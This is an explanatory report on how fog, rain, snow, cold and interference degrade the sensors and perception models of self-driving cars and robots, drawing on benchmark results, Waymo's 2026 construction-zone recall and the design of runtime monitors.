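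Fog reduced visibility to 49 metres on 26 August 2022. The lidar return weakened as visibility decreased below about 750 metres; above that, visibility had no effect. But the number of points recorded on the target increased in the fog, probably because water on the target's surface scattered more of the light. A monitor that only counted points could therefore have wrongly indicated that conditions were improving.

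Rain can blur a camera's image by leaving droplets on its window, each of which acts as a small, badly shaped lens. On a rainy day in October, a downpour was followed by lighter rain of less than 7 mm per hour. At times the camera's image was less sharp in the light rain than it had been in heavier rain that morning, because droplets had formed on the window.

Falling rain affects lidar relatively little at short distances. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a literature review, gives the example of rain at 2 mm per hour cutting a lidar's range from 2 km to 1.2 km. This loss of range would hardly affect the lidar's ability to detect a person 40 metres away, but a drop of water on its window could.

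When low sun or a headlight shines into a camera's lens, the pixels reach their maximum value and record no detail. Software can shorten the exposure, but a pedestrian in the shade may then be too dark to detect. A wet road adds reflections, and droplets on the lens spread the glare over more of the image. As the August fog cleared after sunrise, conditions improved for a human driver, but the camera that Smith and colleagues tested began to overexpose the white parts of its target, and the sharpness readings became unstable.

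### Radar and ultrasonic sensors

Car radars commonly work at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, and Panwar and colleagues treat their effect on radar as negligible. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength, so *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, identifies rain as the weather that affects radar most.

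Smith and colleagues measured the effect in the October downpour. In rain of more than 100 mm per hour, mixed with some hail, the return from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength. Over the whole day, the return fell by about 0.16 decibels for each millimetre of rain per hour. If all of the loss in the downpour occurred in the air, it would be proportional to distance, so the return from a pedestrian 40 metres away would fall by about 4.6 decibels, to about a third of its normal strength.

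However, fog in the air accounted for only some of the loss. During a fog on 18 March 2022, radar returns kept weakening for hours while visibility stayed at roughly the same low level. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water that gathered on the targets and the sensor. The return from one target was still low after the fog had cleared. Radar works through foggy air, but it can lose signal when its cover gets wet.

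Even a strong radar signal gives a coarse picture. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 4-millimetre wave from a 10-centimetre antenna therefore forms a beam of about 0.04 radians, which is 1.6 metres wide at 40 metres. If the woman stands beside a parked car, the radar may merge the two into one object unless their distances or speeds differ. People also reflect radio waves much more weakly than cars do.

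Radar is also prone to multipath errors. Its waves can bounce off a crash barrier or a wall on the way to an object or back, so the echo seems to come from somewhere else. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list the resulting "ghost targets" among the causes of false obstacle detections. Ghost targets can appear even in good weather if the surroundings are reflective, as in a tunnel.

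Ultrasonic sensors, which cars use for parking and many indoor robots use to avoid obstacles, measure distances of up to a few metres by timing echoes. According to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, precipitation affects them less than the other sensors, but a film of water on the sensor can dampen the sound. Temperature also affects them, because sound travels at about 343 metres per second at 20 °C and 319 at −20 °C. At −20 °C, a sensor that assumed the higher speed would measure an obstacle 3 metres away as being about 3.2 metres away. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so sensors normally correct for temperature.

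### Knowing where the machine is

A vehicle can also lose track of its own position. Satellite navigation signals have wavelengths of around 20 centimetres, so fog and rain hardly affect them. Tall buildings are a greater problem because they block the signals of some satellites and reflect those of others. This can shift the calculated position by several metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

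Inertial sensors can fill gaps in the data from other sensors. They measure acceleration and rotation inside the machine, so they work in any visibility, but their errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is ½*bt*². If a change in temperature shifts the reading by 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. A car could therefore use inertial sensors alone to finish a short stop, but not to complete a longer journey.

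Many robots also compare lidar data with a stored map, and snow can change the landscape so much that a robot loses its position even if its sensors are clean and working. *FoMo* (2026) presents recordings from a robot that covered 64 km in a Canadian forest over a year. Snow lay more than a metre deep in open areas, and the snowbanks beside the road often rose above three metres. The paper also cites an earlier field test in which a system that combined lidar and inertial sensors lost its position after a snowstorm because the shape of the ground had suddenly changed.

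### Snow in the air and on the sensor

Falling snow adds false points to lidar data. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) analysed scans from winter drives in northern Michigan and found that snowflakes made up between 0.69% and 28.34% of the points, about 9% on average. Cars returned more points in the snowiest scans, seemingly because snow had settled on them. Yang and Bos suggest that a layer of snow makes a car slightly larger and covers its shiny paint with a surface that scatters light in all directions, but they have not yet tested this explanation.

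A lidar's laser wavelength may also affect how well it works in snow. *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* (2026), from the British research project Sim4CamSens, reports shorter ranges and weaker returns in heavy snow. The effect appeared stronger for a lidar at 1,550 nanometres than for one at 905, possibly because water absorbs the longer wavelength more. However, the data covered only 30 seconds of one snowfall.

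Snow that sticks to a sensor can be worse than snow in the air. *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* (Aksoy, 2025) presents results from ROADVIEW, a European project on automated driving in extreme weather. In one recording, wet, sticky snow visibly degraded the lidar data and the camera image within 8.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers almost 120 metres. The radar degraded more gradually.

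*Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) reports an experiment at Ontario Tech University in Canada. Researchers placed a 905-nanometre lidar behind a plexiglass cover, six metres from a snow gun, and recorded how much of a target it could detect. Snow gradually built up on the cover until the lidar detected nothing. When the researchers doubled the flow of water to the gun, the detected area shrank about 38% faster.

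Wet snow, made at about −5 °C, stuck better than dry snow made at −15 °C, as the researchers expected. Between 88% and 96% of the wet snow that reached the cover stayed there, compared with 70% to 82% of the dry snow. Yet the lidar lost its target sooner in dry snow. The researchers attribute this to the dry snow's larger, looser particles, which blocked more light.

This ranking may not apply on the road. The lidar stood still in almost no wind, but the airflow around a moving car could blow dry snow off its sensors and leave wet snow behind. The chamber's temperature also drifted between −8 °C and −2 °C during tests meant to run at −5 °C.

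### What cold does to the machine

Cold causes problems even without snow. Frost can cover a lens overnight. Condensation forms when a cold surface meets warm, damp air, so the pallet robot may navigate well inside the cold store but lose its camera image as it leaves. Designers add heaters, water-repellent coatings and small wipers. Heaters and wipers use energy, and wipers can scratch the surface they clean.

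Moving parts inside a sensor can freeze too. *LiDAR Performance Review in Arctic Conditions*, an older study, describes this in spinning lidars below −10 °C and notes that cold can also change the laser light. In swirling snow, some of the lidars lost more than half of their echoes.

A cold lithium-ion battery has less usable energy and a higher internal resistance, so its voltage drops further when the machine draws a burst of power. Suppose a legged robot has a 48-volt battery whose resistance is 0.1 ohms when warm and 0.3 ohms when cold. If the robot briefly draws 40 amperes to recover from a stumble, the voltage drops by 4 volts when the battery is warm and by 12 volts when it is cold. The drop to 36 volts could trigger the battery's protective cut-off, and the robot would lose power just when it needed its motors to stay upright.

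Grease thickens in the cold, so joints become stiff and motors have to work harder. Some robots that work beside people detect a collision from an unexpected rise in motor current, and a stiff joint causes a similar rise. The robot may then stop when it hasn't hit anything. If its designers raise the threshold to avoid these stops, it will push harder against a person before it reacts. Letting the joints warm up before work starts avoids much of the problem.

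The maximum force a tyre or foot can exert along the ground is the load on it multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which is around 0.7 or more on dry asphalt and can fall to about 0.1 on ice. On ice, a car takes much longer to stop, and a walking robot may fall if it places its foot at an angle that would have been safe on dry ground. Thawing can also cause problems. *FoMo* mentions a robot that got stuck in a mud pit that had been frozen hard in winter.

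### Random errors, interference, jamming and sound

Engineers use the word "noise" for several unrelated problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Random sensor noise makes readings fluctuate slightly even when the scene has not changed. Camera images become grainy at night because the sensor collects little light and the electronics amplify the weak signal. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the random error to a tenth of that of a single reading. Averaging 100 images of a foggy street also removes the grain, but it does not restore the contrast lost to the fog. Taking the images also requires time, during which a pedestrian can move.

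Electromagnetic interference from motors, welding machines and radio transmitters can induce voltages in a robot's cables, which may corrupt a reading or interrupt a message. Sensors can also disturb each other. Possenti and colleagues describe crosstalk, in which a lidar or radar picks up signals from another vehicle's sensors and records them as structured noise. They also note that a lidar's laser can permanently damage a camera's pixels. Shielded cables and coded pulses reduce interference, but a street full of robotaxis has many more transmitters than a test track.

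Jamming usually means deliberate interference. Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth, and their signals arrive so weak that a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. A jammed receiver typically reports that it has no position. Spoofing, in which someone broadcasts false satellite signals, can be more dangerous because the receiver may report a wrong position as if it were normal.

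Loud sound can interfere with sensors. Compressed-air tools and lorry brakes produce ultrasound that can hide the echoes an ultrasonic sensor needs. Many small gyroscopes, which measure rotation, contain a vibrating mass. A loud tone close to the mass's natural frequency can shake it and produce a false reading, which is serious for a drone that relies on the gyroscope to stay level.

Noise can also prevent a robot from hearing a person. In the open, a voice drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a shout of 85 decibels at one metre is about 67 decibels at eight metres. Factory noise of 85 decibels at the robot would have about 60 times the power of that shout. Directional microphones and filters can recover some of the difference, but a worker who shouts "stop" cannot count on the robot to detect it.

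### When several sensors fail together

Adding a different kind of sensor, the usual remedy for a weak one, helps less when the same weather impairs both. Suppose it is foggy 5% of the time, and a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in 2% of cases in clear air and 80% in fog. Each sensor then misses 5.9% of pedestrians overall. If the misses were unrelated, both sensors would miss the same person in 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.35% of cases. But most misses occur in the same fog, so even if they are otherwise unrelated, the figure is 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.8², or about 3.2%, roughly nine times as high.

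A radar that missed 5% of pedestrians in any weather would reduce the joint figure to about 0.16%. This reduction is the main reason for combining sensors that use different parts of the spectrum. But the calculation holds only if nothing affects all three sensors at once, and the field evidence contradicts that. Smith and colleagues found that the radar, lidar and camera all needed time to recover after heavy rain stopped, most likely because their windows and the targets were still wet. In the ROADVIEW recording, the radar lasted longer than the other sensors, but the same snow was covering it.

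Simulations can hide this problem. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar improved vehicle detection at every fog density, but they applied no fog effects to the simulated radar data because droplets in the air barely weaken the signal. Their result supports using radar alongside cameras and lidars in fog, as long as the radar's cover stays dry. Their dataset also contains no pedestrians, who are harder for radar to detect than cars.

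Even in good weather, one problem can impair two sensors at once if they share a power supply or a clock, or sit behind the same dirty windscreen. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of lasting damage and dirt on sensors for the US road safety agency. Road grime and poor repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range. The effect on complete cars varied from none to the shutdown of a driver-assistance feature, depending partly on how much each system relied on the affected sensor.

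A camera that works in fog or glare alone may fail when both occur together, and a slight lidar misalignment may matter only when snow already hides most of the target. Possenti and colleagues call such combinations "synergistic" faults, counting weather effects as faults, and found that earlier research had covered them only marginally. Their free software can add 94 kinds of sensor problem, at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, so developers can at least simulate conditions that seldom occur on a test drive.

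## How much worse do AI models perform in bad weather and unfamiliar situations?

Engineers can measure how much a sensor problem affects a perception model by running the model on the affected data and counting its mistakes. Recent results vary widely. One camera detector trained on clear days lost no accuracy on average in real fog, but lost more than half at night. One robot-arm policy succeeded in 94% of ordinary simulated trials, but in 7% when the arm started in a different pose. Both results depend on what the researchers counted as a mistake and which errors they averaged.

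### How researchers measure robustness

Researchers typically compare a trained model's accuracy in clear conditions with its accuracy in bad weather, without changing the model between tests. They either use recordings of real weather or add simulated weather to clear recordings, usually at several levels of severity. KITTI-C is a well-known example of the simulated approach. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes it as 27 kinds of simulated corruption for cameras and lidars, each at five levels.

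An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A box normally counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Researchers measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common minimum is an IoU of 0.5.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If the detector ignores low-confidence boxes, precision usually rises and recall falls. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

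Suppose a test contains five pedestrians. In clear weather the detector draws four boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the two missed pedestrians count as zero:

AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.55

In fog it draws three boxes, which are right, wrong and right:

AP = (1 + 0.667 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.333

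The relative drop is the loss divided by the clear score:

(0.55 − 0.333) / 0.55 = 39%

Some papers would report this as a drop of 22 points, which sounds smaller. Averaging over classes makes the drop smaller still. If the AP for cars falls only from 0.85 to 0.83, mAP falls from 0.70 to 0.58, a relative drop of 17%.

### Camera detectors in real weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from a driving dataset called BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on about 3,100 images from ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The most accurate of the five in clear weather, YOLO11m, scored as follows:

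| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (AP) | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.835 | 0.652 |
| Person (AP) | 0.639 | 0.573 | 0.488 | 0.575 | 0.418 |
| Bus (AP) | 0.623 | 0.693 | 0.299 | 0.260 | 0.139 |
| Truck (AP) | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.499 | 0.392 | 0.057 |
| All classes (mAP) | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 |
| Relative drop in mAP | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | |

The last row gives the drops for fog, rain, snow and night in that order.

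Fog lowered the detector's score for people by 10%, but the average score did not fall because scores for buses and trucks improved. The 23 buses in the foggy images counted as much towards that average as 2,134 cars. At the confidence threshold used for the reported recall, YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people in clear weather, 45% in fog and 36% at night.

The two sets of images differ in camera and place as well as weather. ACDC includes views of the same places in normal conditions, which could have separated these effects, but Mahin and colleagues took their clear-weather scores from BDD100K. Their figures therefore describe how a model performs in bad weather in a new place, a combination a robotaxi company might encounter when it expands.

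### Lidar, radar and combined systems

*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar data from about 35,000 moments of driving in real weather. The scores below are average precision (AP) for cars up to 72 metres ahead, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Sensors | Model | Normal | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Voxel-RCNN | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 37.2 |
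| Camera and lidar | VPFNet | 81.2 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 36.9 |
| Camera and radar | DPFT | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Radar | RADE-Net | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 67.6 |

Both lidar systems lost about 55% of their normal score in heavy snow, and the camera helped little. The radar system scored much higher in fog than in normal weather, which cannot be an effect of the fog itself. The paper attributes this to differences in the number and distance of the labelled objects. Comparing models within one kind of weather is therefore more reliable than comparing one model across several. The lidar model scored 21 points higher than the radar model in normal weather but 30 points lower in heavy snow.

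These results provide little evidence about how well radar detects pedestrians. When RADE-Net had to detect several classes, its AP was 57 for cars and 5 for pedestrians, partly because people reflect radio waves weakly and appear rarely in the dataset. Radar would have to be far better than this to reliably detect a woman in fog, as assumed in the earlier calculation with three sensors. The work received funding from Infineon, which makes radar chips.

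A simulation can keep the scenes the same and degrade one sensor at a time. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, which tests a model that combines camera and lidar data into a map seen from above. They used 6,019 validation samples from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. They blurred patches of the camera images to imitate a dirty or misted lens, and deleted lidar points at random to imitate the effect of weather.

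| Input to the model | Clear mAP | Degraded mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, camera degraded | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41% |
| Lidar only, lidar heavily degraded | 64.7 | 34.1 | 47% |
| Both, camera degraded | 68.5 | 65.7 | 4% |
| Both, lidar heavily degraded | 68.5 | 50.1 | 27% |

Combining the sensors clearly helped when one of them still worked, although the model depended much more on the lidar. But real fog would impair both sensors at once and would not thin out the lidar data evenly.

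### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded real fog and snow on about 700 km of roads around Beijing with a camera, a lidar and two radars. They also applied several published weather simulations to their own clear-weather recordings. They tested detectors trained on clear-weather data on both the real and the simulated bad weather. The table shows average precision (AP) for cars, with a range where the simulation methods gave different results.

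| Weather | Camera, real | Camera, simulated | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |

The camera ranges leave out one method, Robo3D, which gave the same score for every condition and so probably did not change the images. Simulated fog was about three to four times too easy for the camera model but too hard for the lidar model, so an engineer who relied on it would overestimate how well the camera model performs in real fog and underestimate the lidar model. Some of the gap between simulated and real results may arise because the two datasets show different traffic.

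Even if simulated scores are wrong, they could still show which of several models is the most robust. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on models that label every pixel of a street image. Averaged over 15 simulated corruptions, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores in real bad conditions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.87 between simulated and real snow, 0.35 between simulated and real fog, and 0.27 between simulated brightness changes and real night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

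Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That is reasonable for choosing between models on average. For fog, however, the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.35, so simulated fog scores explain only about 12% of the variation in real ones. A company that needs to know whether its robotaxis can drive in fog still has to test them in real fog. Panwar and colleagues give the same advice to users of their own simulated dataset.

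### Why a model can be confidently wrong

Engineers can add examples of fog to the training data, but an overturned lorry or a person in an unusual costume may resemble nothing in that data, and the model's confidence score may still be high.

A classifier typically computes a score *z* for each class it knows and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities for the known classes add up to 1, so for an unknown object the model still divides that total among labels that may all be wrong. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference *d* between the scores, and the formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

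Suppose a model scores "post" 2 points higher than "person" when it sees the tall, thin shapes in its training images, which makes its confidence 88%. If someone then walks past carrying a ladder upright, and this shape is three times as pronounced and the score grows in proportion, the lead rises to 6 points and the confidence in "post" to 99.8%. The confidence formula doesn't measure how far an image is from the training data, so a less familiar image can produce a higher confidence.

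Many detectors score each class separately, so they can reject every class for an object and treat it as background. The detector then draws no box, and the planning software does not receive even a low confidence score.

Researchers check confidence scores with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct. If boxes with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2. Mahin and colleagues found that the calibration error of one detector, DETR, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. YOLO11m's fell at night, from 0.021 to 0.014, even though its mAP more than halved. Calibration error can fall while detection gets worse because it covers only the boxes a detector draws, not the people it misses.

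A situation can also be unfamiliar even when every object in it is familiar. Floodwater can look like an ordinary wet road, and its depth is not visible from the surface. At an emergency scene, a model may correctly identify a fire engine, a hose and a police officer, but the planner may still fail to leave the area or avoid driving over the hose, which better object detection would not fix.

Researchers cannot calculate the relative drop in performance for situations on which nobody has collected data. Much of the evidence therefore comes from vehicles in service, and it grows as fleets expand. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was deploying cars to 15 US cities and that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had no scripted response.

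### Waymo's construction-zone recall

Motorway construction is common, but the layout of signs, cones and closed lanes differs from site to site. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the driving software of 3,871 vehicles because the vehicles could enter construction zones at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives the sequence of events.

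On 11 April one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures that made its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day, and on 8 June decided to issue a recall.

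The company gave two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. In the second case, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because the planner ranked another hazard as more dangerous. More training images of cones would address only the first cause, which is a perception problem.

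To address both problems, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, changed their priorities, and made them slow down when they might be in one. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles in those zones, provided better information about planned closures, and made more remote assistance possible. Updates began on 16 June, motorway service started to resume on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June.

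The April measures did not prevent the events in May, which suggests that a fix can be narrow. Information about planned closures helps only if somebody has recorded the closure, and a car must still interpret the cones in front of it. The report describes 13 events and no injuries, but it does not give the number of construction zones that Waymo's cars passed safely, so it cannot provide a failure rate. NHTSA lists the estimated share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, since they all ran the same software. Seven Waymo cars misread a row of cones on the same day, whereas a human driver's mistake would have affected only one car.

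### Robots that learn to act from images and instructions

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a tin of soup. The best policies succeed in more than 95% of ordinary trials.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. Three of them, OpenVLA, π₀ and OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 77%, 94% and 97% of trials with the scene unchanged. The table shows their success rates after the changes, and those of a newer policy from *JevVLA* (2026).

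| Change | OpenVLA | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | JevVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1% | 16% | 60% | 76% |
| Lighting | 4% | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| Layout of objects | 32% | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| Sensor noise | 19% | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4% | 7% | 37% | 66% |

The newer policy is much more robust, but it still fails about a third of the time when the starting pose changes. Its adaptation method accounts for little of the improvement, since the policy scored only 1.5 points lower overall without it.

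A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a model cope much better with changes in camera position and lighting. When Fei and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one, success fell from 60% to 17% after a change of camera position and from 86% to 68% in altered lighting. The wrist camera moves with the gripper and views the object from close up, so a change in the outside view affects it less.

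Other tests suggest that some policies had memorised the tasks. They often worked despite extra objects on the table but failed when the target object was in a new position. When Fei and colleagues replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task. Designers therefore cannot rely on such a policy to follow a verbal correction.

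Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran a broader test of seven policies in 93,800 simulated trials. They used 22 kinds of disturbance, including delayed commands and errors in the robot's sense of its own position, at three levels of severity. The policies' success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most on average, to about a third of the normal rate.

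Testing at several severity levels revealed sudden failures that a single test might have missed. A policy called π₀.₅ kept 67% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, 36% with medium blur and 0.5% with strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three levels. Two others, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, succeeded in 95% of trials without disturbance but differed by almost 8 points under disturbance, so the ordinary score did not show which was more robust.

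All of these trials took place in simulation, mostly with one disturbance at a time. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another benchmark for robot policies, includes a test that applies all its changes at once, which may be closer to difficult conditions in a real warehouse. Success rates also do not measure danger, because a robot that stops short of a tin and one that swings its arm into a worker both count as failures.

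### How much do the remedies help?

Training object detectors on simulated fog may not help them in real fog. Because images of real fog are scarce, Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added simulated fog to about 270,000 clear images. People preferred their fog to an older simulation in 93% of comparisons, but detectors trained on simulated fog did slightly worse on 1,140 real foggy images than one trained only on clear weather.

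Training on roughly 800 real foggy images raised mAP to 0.255, compared with about 0.06 for models trained without any. Part of that gain came from the model learning the dataset's cameras and roads, because the training and test images belonged to the same dataset. Training on simulated fog before real fog helped only after Mohamed and Huang increased the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training changes the model. At the standard rate, it made the result worse.

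Adding sensors can bring larger gains. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added lidar to a camera and radar system and raised its average precision for detecting cars in a bird's-eye view from 41.5 to 66.4 across all weather in the K-Radar dataset. Adding a camera to a system that already had lidar and radar hardly helped at first. When snow, rain or fog covered the whole image, the camera lowered the score from 59.0 to 55.6 because the model still used the obscured image.

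Park and colleagues then trained the model to estimate which parts of an image were reliable and to give the rest less weight. This restored the score to 59.0 when the image was fully obscured and raised the overall score from 77.5 to 82.0. The extra processing slowed the system from 5.4 to 4.2 images per second on their hardware. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 3.3 metres between images instead of 2.6.

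Larger models are more accurate, but they still lose accuracy in bad weather. Mahin and colleagues tested two sizes of the YOLOv8 detector. The larger one scored 11% higher in clear weather and 15% higher on average in bad conditions. It kept 75% of its clear-weather accuracy in bad conditions, while the smaller one kept 73%.

*RobustVLA* (2025) reports that training the robot-control model π₀ to tolerate disturbances raised its success rate from 51% to 94% with random noise in the observations, but only from 23% to 42% when a constant error shifted the robot's movements. Its success rate without disturbances fell by just half a percentage point.

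| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog instead of clear training data | mAP in real fog | 0.065 | 0.059–0.063 |
| Simulated fog before training on real fog | mAP in real fog | 0.255 | up to 0.267 |
| Camera added to lidar and radar | AP for cars, all weather | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| The same, with unreliable image areas given less weight | AP for cars, all weather | 77.5 | 82.0 |
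| Larger camera detector | mAP at night | 0.256 | 0.316 |
| Robustness training for a robot policy | Success with shifted movements | 23% | 42% |

The results in each row come from different tests, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. Still, the evidence is stronger for real data and additional kinds of sensor than for simulated fog or a larger model. None of these remedies would have fixed the error in Waymo's planner, which gave the wrong priority to a row of cones.

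### How an average can hide dangerous errors

Developers often choose between models by their average score, which can favour a model that is more dangerous in bad weather. Suppose a robotaxi drives in fog 2% of the time. The old model misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, or 1.38% overall. A new model misses 0.5% in clear air and 40% in fog, or 1.29% overall. The new model has the better average but is twice as likely to miss a pedestrian in fog.

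The timing of errors matters too. Suppose two detectors have the same recall, each finding 90% of the pedestrians in a set of images. The first misses everyone in one image out of ten, and tracking software can easily fill these gaps. The second finds nine people in every image but never detects the tenth. If a car has a second and a half before it must start braking for a woman 40 metres ahead, a camera taking ten images per second will take 15 images in that time. The first detector has many chances to find her, but the second may miss her in all 15.

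Average precision (AP) also combines results from many confidence thresholds, but a car uses particular threshold settings. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises research on bad weather for usually reporting AP or mAP instead of performance at a stated threshold. A detector may have a good AP and still miss too many people at the threshold its developers chose to avoid needless braking.

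One alternative is to set a requirement first and then find the conditions in which a model meets it. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the combinations in which each detector reaches a required F1 score, a combination of precision and recall. This map is more useful than an average for setting an operational design domain (ODD), because it shows the conditions in which the car should slow down or stay in the depot. But F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, so it does not reflect how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to brake for nothing. A safety requirement would need separate limits for false and missed detections, and for each type of road user.

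## Can a machine tell that it can no longer see or understand its surroundings?

Developers can map the conditions in which a detector works, but this protects people only if the car can detect when it has left those conditions during a trip. This requires runtime monitors, which use data from the sensors, the perception model or an outside source such as a weather service to produce a warning, score or measurement for other software. A monitor measures danger indirectly, through something that usually changes when the car can no longer see, such as image sharpness. It fails when that measurement no longer reflects how well the car can see.

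### Monitoring the sensors

A blocked-sensor check uses the last few seconds of raw sensor data and the car's speed to find which parts of the view are covered. As the car drives, the street moves through the camera image but a patch of mud on the lens stays in the same place, so the software can flag any region that hardly changes while the wheels are turning. A lidar with a dirty window records strong reflections from very close range, and a radar under wet snow stops receiving the usual faint echoes from the road.

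An unlit road or a field under fresh snow also gives an image that hardly changes, so the check may report a false blockage. It may miss a thin film of water, because the street still moves through the image even though the details are gone. Counting lidar points is no safer, since Smith and colleagues recorded more points on their target in fog than without it.

A visibility estimate takes in the contrast of objects at different distances and gives a result in metres. Suppose the lane markings 10 metres ahead have a contrast of 0.50 with the road, and similar markings 30 metres ahead have a contrast of 0.20. Contrast falls as exp(−*αR*), so

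*α* = ln(0.50 / 0.20) / (30 − 10) ≈ 0.046 per metre

*V* ≈ 3 / *α* ≈ 65 metres

The planner can compare this figure with the car's stopping distance, which it cannot do with "blocked" or "clear". But the camera will lose sight of a woman in a dark coat well before 65 metres, since the image keeps only about 16% of her contrast at 40 metres. The estimate also describes only the air between the car and the markings, so the planner gets no warning of a fog bank further on. In low sun the estimate can be badly misleading, because the air is clear while the camera's pixels are saturated.

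A third method compares sensors. If the radar detects something 50 metres ahead and the camera model detects nothing, at least one of them is wrong, and the monitor flags the conflict. Radar ghost targets cause false alarms. It is more dangerous when both sensors miss the same object, because the monitor then has no conflict to flag. In the earlier example, a camera and a lidar each missed 80% of pedestrians in fog. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, they disagree in 32% of foggy cases and both miss the pedestrian in 64%. A car with only cameras can compare one camera with another, but glare or fog is likely to affect them all.

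### Monitoring the model

Other monitors check how the perception model interprets the data. The method that requires the least computation uses the model's own confidence score, but this can be high even for an object unlike anything in the training data. An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, gives a better measure of uncertainty. If five networks put the probability that a shape is a person at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, but the wide spread indicates that this average is not very reliable.

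An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times the computing power of one. Its members usually learn from the same images, so they can make the same mistakes. If none of them draws a box around a pedestrian, there are no scores to compare for that pedestrian.

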